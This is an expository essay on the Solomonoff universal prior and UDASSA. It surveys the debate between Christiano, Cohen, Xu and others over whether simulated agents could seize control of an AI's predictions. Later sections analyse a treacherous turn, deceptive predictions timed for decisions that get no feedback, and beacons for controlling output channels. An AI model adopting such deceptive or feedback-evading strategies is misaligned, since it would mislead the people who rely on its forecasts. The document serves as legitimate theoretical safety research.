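| Total | 1.6 × 10<sup>55</sup> | 183 |

A rule could give coordinates instead of referring to stars and planets. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10<sup>80</sup> cubic metres, so specifying one cubic metre and one second takes about 326 bits. Specifying the location by star and planet takes 143 fewer bits, but the program is shorter overall only if it can define "star", "planet" and "surface" in fewer than 143 bits. Neither total includes the instructions for following the sensor and reading it.

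The prior generally won't give all stars equal weight. Suppose some landmark, perhaps the heaviest object in a certain region, takes 30 bits to describe, and the Sun is among the 1,024 stars nearest to it. Ten more bits pick out the Sun, for a total of 40. Compared with the 73-bit address, this raises the Sun's weight by a factor of 2<sup>33</sup>, or about 8.6 billion. Few stars can have an address this short, because the weights of all the addresses can't add up to more than 1. At most 2<sup>40</sup> stars, about one in nine billion, can have an address of 40 bits or fewer. The landmark also has to be simple to describe in a program. "The nearest giant black hole" is short in English, but a program must define a black hole before it can use one as a landmark.

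### UDASSA

If addresses affect the weight of a sensor's readings, they should affect the weight of a person's experiences too. This is the idea behind UDASSA ("universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption"), a theory about which observer you should expect to be. The wiki page *UDASSA* credits Wei Dai with proposing it on a mailing list and suggests that Christiano reinvented it in 2011. Finney wrote the best-known summary. Christiano wrote that UDASSA has serious shortcomings, but that he would not feel comfortable using any other framework for such questions to make a real decision.

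The theory deals with *observer-moments*, which are stretches of one observer's experience too short for any noticeable change. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you think of your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. The universal distribution gives each observer-moment its weight in the draw, called its *measure*, which is the total weight of all the programs that output a description of it.

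An observer-moment in a simple world with a short extraction rule has more measure than one that is in a complicated world or needs a long extraction rule. Finney's principle is that you are more likely to be an information object with high measure. He admits that this seems to imply you might be a table or the number 3, so he restricts attention to objects similar to us in nature and complexity.

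Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, says the theory would help explain why we find ourselves in a lawful universe, because lawless ones take more bits to describe. It might also weaken the Doomsday argument, by which we should expect humanity's history to end fairly soon because we would be strangely early members of it if it had a huge future. Nelson's reason is that someone surrounded by enormous numbers of people is harder to find, and so has less measure.

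Suppose that about 10<sup>11</sup> people have lived so far, that a later galactic empire has 10<sup>30</sup> inhabitants, and that a 50-bit description can pick out each group. Picking out one person then takes about 37 more bits for an early human and about 100 more for an inhabitant of the empire. One early human has about 10<sup>19</sup> times the measure of one inhabitant of the empire, but the empire has 10<sup>19</sup> times as many people, so the two groups have equal measure. UDASSA therefore makes you equally likely to be in either group, whereas a head count would make it nearly certain that you live in the empire. But if the shortest rules use plain coordinates, every person takes about the same number of bits to pick out, and the head count is right. The previous section's argument that a random inhabited cell probably belongs to an expanding civilisation also rests on the assumption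 that every cell takes the same number of bits to pick out.

### Infinite worlds, duplicates and chance brains

Equal probabilities cannot be assigned to infinitely many observers. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom, 2002) points out that the most favoured cosmological theories imply a world with infinitely many planets and stars. Such a world may contain infinitely many copies of you. Their probabilities cannot be equal and add up to 1, because the total is zero if each copy gets zero and infinite if each gets the same positive amount.

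UDASSA avoids this by numbering the copies 1, 2, 3 and so on, and giving them unequal weights. One standard code writes a number with $k+1$ binary digits as $k$ zeros followed by the digits, which takes $2k+1$ bits. Copy 1 then gets a weight of 1/2, copies 2 and 3 get 1/8 each, and the weights of all the infinitely many copies add up to 1. The copies from number 1,048,576 onwards together get less than a millionth of the total, so an infinite world has no overwhelming advantage over a world with a million copies. The drawback is that one copy gets half of the total weight.

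The effect of a finite number of duplicates is less clear than supporters of UDASSA often suggest. Finney holds that a second copy of you, even an exact one, doubles the measure of your experience. That follows if the extraction rule gives coordinates, since each body has its own address of about the same length. But a rule could also find a certain mind wherever it occurs and then choose among the $n$ places where that mind occurs. Specifying each copy then takes an extra $\log_2 n$ bits, which divides its weight by $n$, so the copies together have no more measure than one person would. UDASSA's answer depends on which kind of rule is shorter.

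Boltzmann brains raise a related problem. Given enough time, chance collisions of particles might form a working brain that has your memories and falls apart a moment later. If a universe lasts long enough, such brains could vastly outnumber ordinary people, and going by numbers alone, you would then probably be one of them. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from the states of observers, discusses whether we can constrain theories of the universe by assuming that we are not Boltzmann brains.

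With plain coordinates, the total measure of Boltzmann brains depends on their density among the places and times a rule can pick out, not on their number. If there are $N$ of them among $2^b$ places and times, locating each one takes $b$ bits and their combined weight is $N/2^b$, which is tiny because they are so rare. Ordinary observers are rare too, but they live near stars, on planets, and early in the history of their universe, so their addresses can be much shorter. A Boltzmann brain in empty space has no nearby landmark to shorten its address. This is an advantage for the theory if ordinary observers have these short addresses, though nobody has worked out the shortest addresses for either group.

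### Objections about the weights

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, came to doubt the prior itself because he could not imagine what would justify choosing one universal machine over the others to define an objective measure. Finney answers that, because of dominance, the choice changes the measure by at most a constant factor. In another wiki entry, *UDASSA*, King and Ravid make a similar claim about rival assumptions about which observer you are. They say the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any rival has a bound that depends only on the rival's complexity.

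However, a constant of 500 bits would exceed the 326-bit address above, and duplicates can't use anything they have seen to correct a bad choice of machine, because they share all their evidence so far. Nelson adds that an ordinary Turing machine would probably compute the points of spacetime in some fixed order. He would expect to see signs of that order, but the universe looks much the same in every place and direction.

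Dai also complained that the prior excludes too much. Mathematics includes far more than computation, and he saw no way to be sure that uncomputable structures don't exist. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney had already conceded that a related example from Dai had force. The example was a device that solves the halting problem by telling whether any given program will ever stop. The universal distribution gives such devices a probability of zero. Nelson thinks this counts in favour of the theory, because evidence could refute its prediction that no such device exists.

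Then there is the extra measure that goes to people at convenient addresses. Put a thousand people with identical experiences in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000, and use the code for whole numbers described earlier. Room 1 gets about half of the measure and room 1,000 gets about two millionths. If everyone bets at even odds on being in one of the first three rooms, 997 of them lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, as Nelson reports, drew a practical consequence from this feature: you might spend your money on a unique arrow pointing at yourself, to make yourself easier to find. (Agents who wanted a program to read them out would have the same reason to make themselves conspicuous.)

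Although Dai rejects UDASSA, he doesn't think the arrow is a devastating objection to it. Having an arrow would be good, other things equal, but the resources might do more good elsewhere, and nobody knows how much measure an arrow would add. Another reply is that the real extraction rule is unlikely to use room numbers, and if we can't tell which people have short extraction rules, we might as well treat everyone equally. Carlsmith considers this reply and finds that it gives up much of what made the theory attractive. An infinite world requires unequal weights, so the inequality can't just be the result of a bad example, and if the weights are nearly equal up to some enormous number of people, the theory again strongly favours crowded worlds. He thinks we have almost no idea which extraction rules are shortest, and that people tend to assume whichever rule gives the answer they wanted.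 I find this the most damaging objection, because it applies to almost every result above.

Physical size raises a similar problem. Christiano imagined a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of you and could split into two computers, each one atom thick. As he applies UDASSA, the thick computer gets twice the measure of a thin one, because a rule can point to either layer. He accepts this because he finds the alternative worse. If two thin computers counted for twice as much as the thick one, splitting it would matter morally, yet there seems to be no definite moment when the extra value would appear.

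Dai asked whether you would really be indifferent between moving to the thinner computer and letting a coin toss decide whether your simulation ends. Both halve your measure, although you would never notice the move. One reply is that the extraction rule might follow the computation instead of listing atoms. The rule would then need hardly any extra bits if the computer lost a layer, so thickness would stop mattering, but a true split would still require a bit to specify which half to follow. Another reply is to accept that it can be vague when one mind becomes two, just as it is vague when grains become a heap.

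### Why Dai gave the view up

Dai's main argument against the self-selection half of the theory, in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), doesn't depend on extraction rules. Dai imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and offers to support your family if you win a game. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die, and you must say whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. All the copies run identically, so they all give the same answer.

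Dai treats the ten outcomes as ten universes. There are 91 copies of you in the universe where the die shows 0 and one in each of the other nine. On the self-selection assumption, the probability that you are in the universe with the 0 is 91/100. But Dai would say "not 0", because your family then gets the money in nine universes out of ten. That is the outcome he cares about, and the number of copies doesn't affect it.

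Finney replied that the case may prove less than it seems to. Even if the copies went on to live different lives for days, so that most people would agree you were probably one of the 91, you would still choose the answer that benefits your family, even if another answer was more probable. Dai took this as his point, since if we end up ignoring the probability, we can decide by looking directly at the outcomes. Stathis Papaioannou, another participant, noted that the case works only because the family isn't copied along with you, and that a selfish reward would change the problem. A later comment on Dai's repost, *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, challenged the 91 per cent itself. If it takes about $\log_2 90$ extra bits to say which copy you are, the universe with the copies has no more measure than any of the others, and the probability of a 0 stays at one in ten.

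That last reply may save the universal distribution from this example, but Dai had another reason to give up probabilities of this kind. Suppose you believe that universes A and B both exist. You would most like an apple in A and an orange in B. Next best is an orange in A and an apple in B, then apples in both, and last oranges in both. Wanting variety is not obviously irrational, but standard decision theory can't represent these preferences, because it values the outcome in each universe separately and adds up the values, weighted by probability. Preferring the first option to the third would then mean that an orange is better than an apple in B, while preferring the second to the fourth would mean the opposite.

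Dai moved on to updateless decision theory, in which you choose by considering what your choice would bring about in all the worlds where you might be making it. He now considers himself to be living in both a lawful world and one where physics changes next month, instead of asking how likely he is to be in the lawful one. He acts as if he were only in the lawful world because he cares much less about worlds that take so many bits to describe. On this view, people can weight worlds differently, so there doesn't need to be an objectively correct universal machine, and someone who cares equally about the people in room 1 and room 1,000 isn't making a mistake.

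## The argument that the universal prior is malign

Reading an ordinary sensor out of a simulated universe may take many more bits than simulating some world with agents in it. In a November 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that this difference could let the agents take over forecasts of what the sensor will read. In his example, people build a camera in 2020, collect its bits and condition the universal prior on them. An AI then uses the prior's forecasts of the next bits to make economically important decisions. Christiano concluded that agents in simulated worlds would probably control those forecasts.

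### Six premises

Christiano didn't number his premises, but the argument needs these six:

1. The intended model, which simulates our universe and reads the actual camera, takes many bits.
2. Some worlds with agents take few bits.
3. Some of those agents want to influence predictors in other worlds.
4. They can find the likely output channels of their own world and control them.
5. They aim at the predictions that matter, which saves them the bits needed to single those out (the anthropic update).
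6. They predict correctly until a decisive moment and then predict falsely (the treacherous turn).

Premise 1 follows from the length of the code needed to find and read a sensor. Christiano expected the intended model to be much shorter than anything existing compression software could produce, but long enough that a different program might be shorter.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* supports this premise with a guess that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information, while a world with agents would take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe. But the agents' program has to print the same observations, including every accident of history that shows up in them, so their size favours neither that program nor the intended model. The comparison depends on whether the agents' program is shorter than the intended model.

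Premise 3 requires only a minority of civilisations to have the motive. A civilisation that discovers that its physics is simple can infer that short programs simulate it, and that its behaviour therefore affects the universal prior. Control over the prior would give it control over decisions made elsewhere using the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that if a predictor in another world used the prior to decide which program to write and run next, the agents could steer it towards a program that recreates them there. Christiano argues that we can judge such motives from our own case, because we are a civilisation too, and that there is a real chance we would do anything we had a plausible reason to do. If one civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt, restricting attention to those that do adds only about ten bits to the description.

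Under premise 4, the agents can't see which features of their world the program outputs, so they have to guess. Once they know their world's physics, they can list the ways of reading bits out of it, starting with the simplest, and write their message in the places those rules read from. In a grid that began with a single live cell, the position of that cell is an obvious candidate. Xu gives an example from our own world, a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could make that program print whatever we liked by moving iron around.

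That extraction rule is long and has little weight, so agents would look for shorter ones, and they could use many channels at once. Most of their guesses can be wrong, because a program that reads a channel they don't control will almost certainly fail to match the camera and drop out without harming the programs that read channels they do control. The agents need the combined weight of their successful guesses to exceed that of the rule that reads the camera.

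### Why the shortest route may be indirect

Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to explain how the shortest program for a camera's record could involve simulating another universe. Python^10 works like ordinary Python, except that you have to type every letter and digit ten times in a row. The computer deletes any that you don't repeat and reduces the rest to single copies. Text inside quotation marks is exempt.

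Printing "Hello, world!" directly in python^10 takes 67 characters, 50 of them for the word "print". But Python's "exec" command runs quoted text as a program. Typing "exec" takes 40 characters, and the rest of the program can go inside quotation marks at its normal length, for a total of 66. That saves only one character, but a program with a thousand letters would shrink from over 10,000 characters to little more than 1,000. Nearly all the shortest programs in python^10 therefore use "exec". If the designers had tried to make python^10 safer by removing a dangerous feature of Python, nearly all the shortest programs would still run their code as ordinary Python, where that feature is available.

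The previous section mentioned three ways to predict what a woman will type next: simulating her room, the Earth or the universe. Xu adds a fourth, simulating a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and copy her typing into their output channel. That universe would do the job of "exec". Setting it up takes a fixed number of bits, but some things that took many bits to specify may then take few.

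The comparison is imperfect because "exec" runs exactly the text it is given, while the inhabitants choose what to output. It is also obvious why "exec" saves space, but another universe does so only if its inhabitants can single out the woman's typing in fewer bits than an extraction rule needs. The argument relies on premise 5 for an explanation of how they could.

### Imitating the strings that matter

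Christiano calls the universal prior $p$. He then considers every situation, in any world, where someone uses $p$ to make an important decision. He defines $q$ as the distribution of the strings that people feed into $p$ in these situations, weighted by the importance of the decision.

Nobody can predict all strings well, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But the agents have no reason to care about most strings. They can simulate other civilisations, find those that use $p$ for something important, and output a string drawn at random from $q$. This might take them billions of years, but the delay doesn't reduce their weight.

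Suppose extraction rules could read 2<sup>60</sup> records out of simple universes, all equally hard to specify, and that 2<sup>10</sup> of these records inform important decisions. Specifying one record among all of them takes 60 bits. The agents choose only among the important ones, so their random choice takes 10 bits. This saves 50 bits, and the program doesn't have to define "important", because the agents work that out themselves. They can also concentrate on predictors whose universal machine gives the agents' own world a short program.

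The intended model gets no such saving, because it identifies the camera by its location and construction, and a camera that an AI relies on is no simpler to describe in those terms than one that nobody watches. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth attributes this to a peculiarity of Solomonoff induction, which does not assume that it is running on a computer and so has no bias towards strings that some predictor is reading. Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he once did, but still has many reservations about it.

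Christiano's next step is to show that imitating $q$ gains weight on average. Let $A$ be the number of bits needed to get agents who imitate $q$, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that the rest of the prior gives to the record $x$. After the predictor has seen $x$, the agents' lead in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{2^{-A}\,q(x)}{r(x)} = \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{r(x)} - A$$

The agents start $A$ bits behind, and the other term is what they gain from the data. If $x$ really is a draw from $q$, the average gain is

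$$D(q \,\|\, r) = \sum_x q(x) \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{r(x)} \ge 0$$

The average can't be negative, because no forecast has a lower average log loss than the true frequencies. For example, if an event happens three times in four, a forecast of 3/4 loses 0.81 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 1/2 and 0.94 bits for 9/10. Across all the places where someone uses $p$ for an important decision, $q$ is by definition the true distribution, so an imitation of $q$ should have a lower average log loss than anything else.

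In the example with 2<sup>60</sup> records, $q$ gives each important record a probability of 2<sup>−10</sup> and the rest of the prior gives it 2<sup>−60</sup>, so the gain is 50 bits. The agents finish 20 bits ahead if $A$ is 30, with odds of about a million to one in their favour, and 20 bits behind if $A$ is 70. The inequality shows only that the average gain is not negative, but the agents need it to be larger than $A$. Christiano found it plausible that, leaving aside programs that do nothing interesting, the agents start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which would make $A$ at most about 20 or 30 bits.

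The gain is also an average over many predictors, so the intended model could still beat the agents for a predictor whose camera has an unusually short description. The agents get the full gain only if they know $q$ exactly, since any error in their imitation reduces it.

### The turn

The agents must reproduce the camera's record correctly for as long as they want to keep their influence, because one wrong bit rules out the program that printed it. Suppose the AI will switch on a new machine only if the prior predicts that the camera will show it working properly. Agents who want the machine switched on would predict this whether or not it was true. With a lead of 20 bits, they would determine the forecast almost completely. If the camera then showed something else, they would lose their weight, but the AI would already have acted. Christiano expects some agents to predict honestly forever,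 but he thinks most would have some aim worth losing their influence for.

The guarantee from the first section limits how often this can happen. In a comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, John Wentworth argued that, because of this guarantee, malign agents would have no influence in any computable world if the predictor had enough data before the first decision. Christiano replied that the agents could choose to lie only about decisions on which the predictor never gets feedback. For instance, if switching on the machine destroys the camera, the predictor receives no later data that could show the forecast was wrong, and earlier data would not have exposed agents who were waiting for such a case.

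### Whether a malign program has to be longer

If a program contains an instruction to switch from correct to false predictions after $N$ bits, it must be longer than a program that simply predicts correctly, because the instruction has to include the time of the switch.

Xu replies that the agents' program contains no such instruction, only laws, a starting state and an extraction rule. The lie follows from what the agents want, just as the agents follow from the laws, so it adds nothing to the program's length. Keeping the agents honest could even take more bits. If one civilisation in eight would never lie, restricting the simulation to honest civilisations adds three bits, while restricting it to the others adds only about 0.2.

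Another version of the objection is that agents trying to deceive a predictor about its camera must first produce what the camera has already recorded. Their program therefore seems to need all the information in the intended model, as well as the agents themselves. The answer is again the anthropic update, because the agents choose the record from a short list of important ones, whereas the intended model has to specify where the record is among everything in its universe.

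But if focusing on important strings saves the agents so many bits, a program without agents might do the same. Such a program could define $p$, search through simple worlds for people who use $p$ to make important decisions, and print the data they feed into it. It would save as many bits as the agents do, without ever falsifying its output. Christiano answers that a program would typically need far more bits to define $p$ than to specify a simple world with agents. In most simple languages, he says, even a simple interpreter for the language is much longer than a program for the simplest rich universe. He agrees that the argument depends on these lengths, and on whether agents really are the shortest way to pick out important strings.

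### Where critics attack

*Malign Prior Arguments*, an online index of the debate, lists ten posts written between 2018 and 2025. Between them, critics have questioned every premise:

| Premise | Main objection |
|---|---|
| 1. The intended model is costly | The cost comes from making hypotheses describe the predictor's own sensor, and a predictor that saw itself as part of the world could avoid much of it |
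| 2. Worlds with agents are cheap | Simple laws may rarely lead to agents |
| 3. Some agents want influence | The computing may cost too much, rival agents may cancel each other out, and perhaps nobody uses the prior |
| 4. They can control the output | Nothing inside a world shows which of its features the program outputs |
| 5. They aim at what matters | A program without agents might find the important strings just as cheaply |
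| 6. They turn at the right moment | Enough data may remove their influence first, and agents who think a wrong bit would end their simulation have reason not to lie |

Another objection applies to premises 4 and 5 together. The agents must understand the prior's users well enough to control them, although running the prior itself may take far more computing power than the agents have. The discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) is partly about whether such a gap can exist, and one participant answers that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

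### Three possible conclusions

In 2018 Vlad Mikulik restated the argument with a single premise. He wrote that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to output the string takes fewer bits to specify than the string's "intended generator", the process we would naturally expect to produce it. Most of the prior probability of those strings therefore comes from programs that contain reasoners.

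In Mikulik's argument, $S$ is the true record of the camera, and $S'$ is a string that agrees with $S$ up to the decisive moment and then differs. No ordinary process produces $S'$, so its intended generator is long, perhaps 500 bits. A program containing a reasoner could be much shorter. The reasoner can search through an immense number of worlds, discover that somebody is about to act on a forecast of $S$, and output $S'$ to change what they do. If this program takes 200 bits, it raises the probability of $S'$ from about 2<sup>−500</sup> to about 2<sup>−200</sup>.

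Mikulik doesn't construct such a program. He argues only that, among so many programs and strings, some cases like this probably exist, and he doubts that the effect reaches most strings. The conclusion that some strings are affected is quite weak, and it need not change anybody's forecast. If the intended model of $S$ takes 190 bits, $S$ is still 1,024 times as probable as $S'$, and the false continuation gets a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

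Before any data come in, agents probably don't hold most of the prior's weight, because programs too simple to contain agents have so much of it. If a ten-bit program prints only zeros, it has 2<sup>70</sup> times the weight of an 80-bit program that contains agents. But agents don't need most of the weight in advance. The all-zeros program is ruled out as soon as the camera records a 1, and by the time of the decision, only programs that have matched the whole record remain.

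Someone who relied on the prior would worry if agents *controlled important predictions*. In the example, this would happen if the program with the reasoner took 180 bits instead of 200, since $S'$ would then be 1,024 times as probable as $S$. Mikulik thought that if the reasoning about Christiano's worlds full of agents was correct, those worlds could make $S'$ about as probable as $S$ for many records like the camera's. Christiano went further and argued that agents would probably make up the largest part of the prior whenever someone used it for a meaningful decision. Showing that some strings are affected only requires a reasoner that takes fewer bits than a very unnatural process, and the program could even contain the reasoner written out in full. But Christiano's claim requires agents who arise from simple laws, guess the right channel and beat the intended model at predicting a real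 camera.

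## Whether agents could control what their program outputs

Agents who want to influence a predictor have to write their message somewhere their own program will read. In 2021 the AI researcher Michael Cohen objected that they could not know where that is, or how the program would turn their message into bits. Christiano defended his argument in more detail in reply, and Cohen eventually assigned a number of bits to each step.

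### A tape that nobody inside can read

Cohen describes each hypothesis as a Turing machine that reads random bits from an input tape, calculates on several work tapes and writes on an output tape. The machine can never read the output tape. All machines with $n$ states equally share a total weight of $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these totals add up to 1 over all values of $n$.

Agents in such a machine live on the work tapes. Since nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, the agents can't learn by experiment what their machine has printed. Even if one work tape happened to hold an exact copy of the output, they couldn't tell that it did.

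Cohen adds that every machine has a twin that prints a 0 wherever the first prints a 1, and vice versa. The twins have the same number of states, so they have the same weight, and their inhabitants live identical lives. If an action makes one machine print a 1, it makes the other print a 0. Agents who wanted the next bit to be a 1 would therefore have no reason to prefer one action over another.

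He also counts the output rules the agents would have to choose from. A machine with ten states, one input tape and two work tapes can be in 10 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 80 situations, because each of the three heads sees a 0 or a 1. In each situation the output rule may print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing, so there are 3<sup>80</sup> possible rules, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Agents who knew everything else about their machine would still have only a 3<sup>−80</sup> chance of guessing the whole rule correctly, which is equivalent to guessing about 127 random bits. Greater intelligence would not help, because the output rule is independent of everything they can study. For example, they might discover that state 7 organises most of their world, but they could not infer from this whether the machine prints in state 7.

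If the agents exist only because somebody uses their machine to make forecasts, its output has presumably matched some stream of data so far. Cohen thinks this indirect evidence should discourage them from writing in conspicuous places. A machine that still has a lot of weight is probably one of the simplest that print the data. If the data came from a simple part of the agents' world, an even simpler machine could probably print it. The agents should therefore expect the output to depend on complicated features of their world, such as the development of their society, which few of their neighbours would let them rearrange.

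This last argument assumes that the machine was already printing the right bits before the agents acted. If the machine starts printing later, the agents can put a complicated record in a simple place, and a simpler machine without agents would have no such record there.

### The camera has the same problem

Christiano agrees that the agents can't know the output rule. But he argues that this doesn't favor the intended model, which reads the predictor's actual camera, because most output rules don't read the camera either. The comparison depends on how much weight the successful rules have for the agents and for the intended model.

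The easiest case is twin machines, whose outputs are the same except that 0 and 1 are swapped. Suppose the camera has recorded 0110 and the agents want the predictor to forecast a 1 next, so they try to print 01101. If they have 0 and 1 the wrong way round, their machine prints 10010. The first bit contradicts the record, so the predictor discards the machine, and the mistake never leads it to forecast a 0. The possibility of a twin halves the agents' weight, but the intended model also has a twin, which prints the negative of what the camera records, so the odds between the agents and the intended model stay the same.

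Christiano accepts that nobody can change the share of sequences in the prior that begin with a 1. But the agents want to make one long string more probable than another that differs only at the end, and the symmetry between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent that.

The 3<sup>80</sup> rules also give the intended model no advantage, because none of them reads a camera. They respond only to the machine's state and the three bits under its heads. Finding a camera in a simulated universe would take many additional states, each of which lengthens the description. Using illustrative numbers he made up, Christiano supposes that a fraction 2<sup>−1000</sup> of all possible extensions of the machine would read a particular camera, while 2<sup>−600</sup> would read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. The agents would then have an advantage of 400 bits.

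Cohen later conceded that if the agents write a certain thousand-bit string somewhere in their world, that string becomes more likely to appear in the output, because the output is simple relative to the world. He said he had been wrong to treat their ignorance as total, but he still thought their control would be extremely limited and imprecise.

### Beacons

According to Christiano, the agents' main advantage is that they try to make their output easy to read, which the people who built the camera did not. In a world that runs on the Game of Life, a camera's data might sit on a hard drive moving through space, with each bit stored as a magnetic pattern made of enormous numbers of cells. A rule that reads the data has to follow the drive and interpret the patterns. A civilisation that knew its physics was the Game of Life could write the same data in a single cell, one bit per time step,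 or near the place where the world's first live cells were.

Christiano mentions many other *beacons*, such as star-sized clumps of matter, unprecedented particle collisions and a quadrillion cameras that all record the same thing. An advanced civilisation could easily produce some of these and use them together, though it would never learn which of them worked. His earlier post concentrated on the simplest places in a world, and he later thought he should have put more emphasis on using many channels.

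A rule that reads one particular cubic metre and second needs the 326-bit address calculated earlier. If agents filled a billionth of their universe's space and time with copies of one message, a rule that picked a place and time at random would hit a copy once in a billion tries, which is equivalent to an address of only 30 bits. Both rules also need instructions for reading what they find, but the agents can choose a format that keeps the instructions for their message short.

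The camera has the advantage of existing earlier in history, and its world may also contain fewer interesting structures that a rule could read instead. Christiano considers both effects small. He challenged Cohen to describe any rule that reads a camera for which Christiano could not find a simpler rule that reads something the agents control.

A beacon is useless if the machine has already printed millions of wrong bits by the time agents can build it. Cohen expected this to be usual, because a simple machine would probably start printing long before its agents evolved, and an instruction to wait for them would be cumbersome. Christiano answers that the agents can ignore channels that have already started and aim at those that start very late or only under conditions that never occur naturally. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds that an instruction to start at some huge time step can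 be nearly as short as one to start at step 0, if the number has a short description. The intended model also needs a late start, since it must print nothing until the camera begins recording.

Other channels may be too fast for the agents to control. A rule might read one cell at every time step, while the agents need billions of steps to work out a single bit of their message. Xu answers that they could finish the calculation first and broadcast the result later. In some worlds no device could change a cell at every time step, and the agents would have to use the simplest channel they could control.

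### Acting one time in a hundred

Beacons use up resources that the agents could spend on other things. Christiano suggests that they could reduce the expected cost by leaving the decision to chance, for example by building beacons with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise ignoring the predictor. The random bits on the machine's input tape decide which happens. Only a hundredth of the possible inputs then lead to beacons, so the agents lose

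$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

of weight, or about 7.

Cohen objected that acting only some of the time reduces the agents' benefit as much as the cost. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes gains nothing by buying them with a probability of 1 per cent, because the expected price and the chance of getting the shoes both fall by a factor of 100. Christiano replied that the agents' influence is not proportional to their weight. If they have 1,000 times the weight of the intended model, they control 99.9 per cent of the forecast. If they act only half the time, they have 500 times its weight and still control 99.8 per cent.

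With a lead of 20 bits, agents who act one time in a hundred keep odds of about 10,000 to one. But if their lead is only 5 bits, the same policy reduces their share of the forecast from 97 per cent to 24 per cent. Agents who act this rarely therefore keep most of the forecast only if they start far ahead of every competitor.

Cohen objected more broadly that Christiano kept using chance to fill gaps in the agents' reasoning. The agents guess the channel at random, then decide at random whether to care. A reasonable agent who can choose between a sure reward of 0.9 and a gamble on 0 or 1 doesn't toss a coin and then act as if it knew how the gamble would turn out. Each departure from reasonable behaviour may take only a few bits, but Cohen thought that together they left little for the agents' goals to explain. Christiano answered that guessing at random is only one of the agents' possible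 strategies, and that if they want influence and choose their best strategy, they should get at least as much as they would by guessing.

### A rival without agents

The agents must beat more than the intended model. A stronger competitor is the program without agents from the previous section, which searches other worlds for important records and prints them unaltered. Christiano dismissed this *direct program* because it has to define the prior, which he expected to take too many bits.

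Cohen doubted that the agents escape this overhead. They have to understand the prior before they can imitate the strings that people feed into it, so elaborate computation must be able to arise in their world. He saw no reason why worlds that organise themselves into life should be more common than worlds that organise themselves into simple computations, among which he counted the anthropically updated prior.

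The rival changes what has to be compared. If $q(x)$ is again the probability of the camera's record $x$ among the important records, the agents and the direct program both need another $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits to hit this particular one. If it takes $A$ bits to get agents who print important records and then lie, and $D$ bits to write the direct program, the agents' lead is

$$\bigl(D - \log_2 q(x)\bigr) - \bigl(A - \log_2 q(x)\bigr) = D - A$$

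If both programs beat the intended model, the camera's complexity cancels, so it no longer matters whether it takes 300 bits or 10,000 to locate the camera.

The agents can't do better in this comparison by concentrating on fewer predictors. If they target only a hundredth of the important records, each record they target gains about 7 bits, but there is a 99 per cent chance that ours isn't among them. Agents in different worlds may choose different targets, but then only a hundredth of those worlds target our record, which cancels the 7-bit gain.

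Christiano accepted this framing of the problem. He concluded that agents who control their channel control practically every important prediction if they outweigh the direct program, but might take over a few predictions at most if the direct program outweighs them.

### Cohen's estimates

Cohen then estimated a range for the length of each part. He gave each range a 50 per cent chance of containing the best estimate he would reach after another hour of work.

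| Step | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a channel well enough to control it | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to imitate important strings | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| Sum for the agents | 96, later 81 | 47–277, later 44–187 |
| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

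The sums come from adding Cohen's figures. His first line, 18 bits, is generous to the agents. It is within the 12 to 32 bits implied by Christiano's guess about two- to four-state machines, but well below 80 bits, the lower end of Xu's tally for a world with agents.

On the first set of figures the direct program is 66 bits shorter, which gives it odds of 2<sup>66</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> to one. With the revised figure for guessing the channel, its lead falls to 51 bits. These odds look decisive, but they are sensitive to Cohen's ranges:

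| Assumption, with the revised figures | Agents | Direct program | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates for both | 81 | 30 | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 1 for the direct program |
| Low ends for both | 44 | 18 | 67 million to 1 for the direct program |
| High ends for both | 187 | 100 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1 for the direct program |
| Best estimate for agents, high end for direct program | 81 | 100 | 520,000 to 1 for the agents |
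| Low end for agents, high end for direct program | 44 | 100 | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1 for the agents |

Cohen calls his ranges fairly correlated, which makes sense because an awkward universal machine would lengthen every program written for it. If the values all move together, the direct program outweighs the agents throughout. The agents outweigh it if, as Christiano believes, the direct program is much harder to write than Cohen thinks while agents remain easy to produce. The table therefore can't settle the dispute, but it does show that the agents can outweigh the direct program only if Christiano is right about how many bits it takes to define the prior, or if they save many bits some other way.

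### Searching for beacons

Christiano's main objection was that Cohen had penalized the agents' program more than necessary. The direct program can search many worlds for its target, whereas Cohen's version of the agents' program runs one world and then depends on the output happening to start late and the agents happening to guess the right channel. Christiano proposed a program that also searches many worlds, but looks for a conspicuous pattern that agents could make. For instance, it might print the sequence that occurs most often, or whatever the highest-energy experiments encode.

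A search of this kind would replace the first three lines of Cohen's table, which total 61 bits with the revised figure. The program would no longer need to specify one world, and the agents could build their beacons to suit the search. Christiano thought it extremely likely that a beacon pattern would be easier to specify than an important prediction. For any program that looks for important decisions, he expected to find a simpler one that looks for something agents could build.

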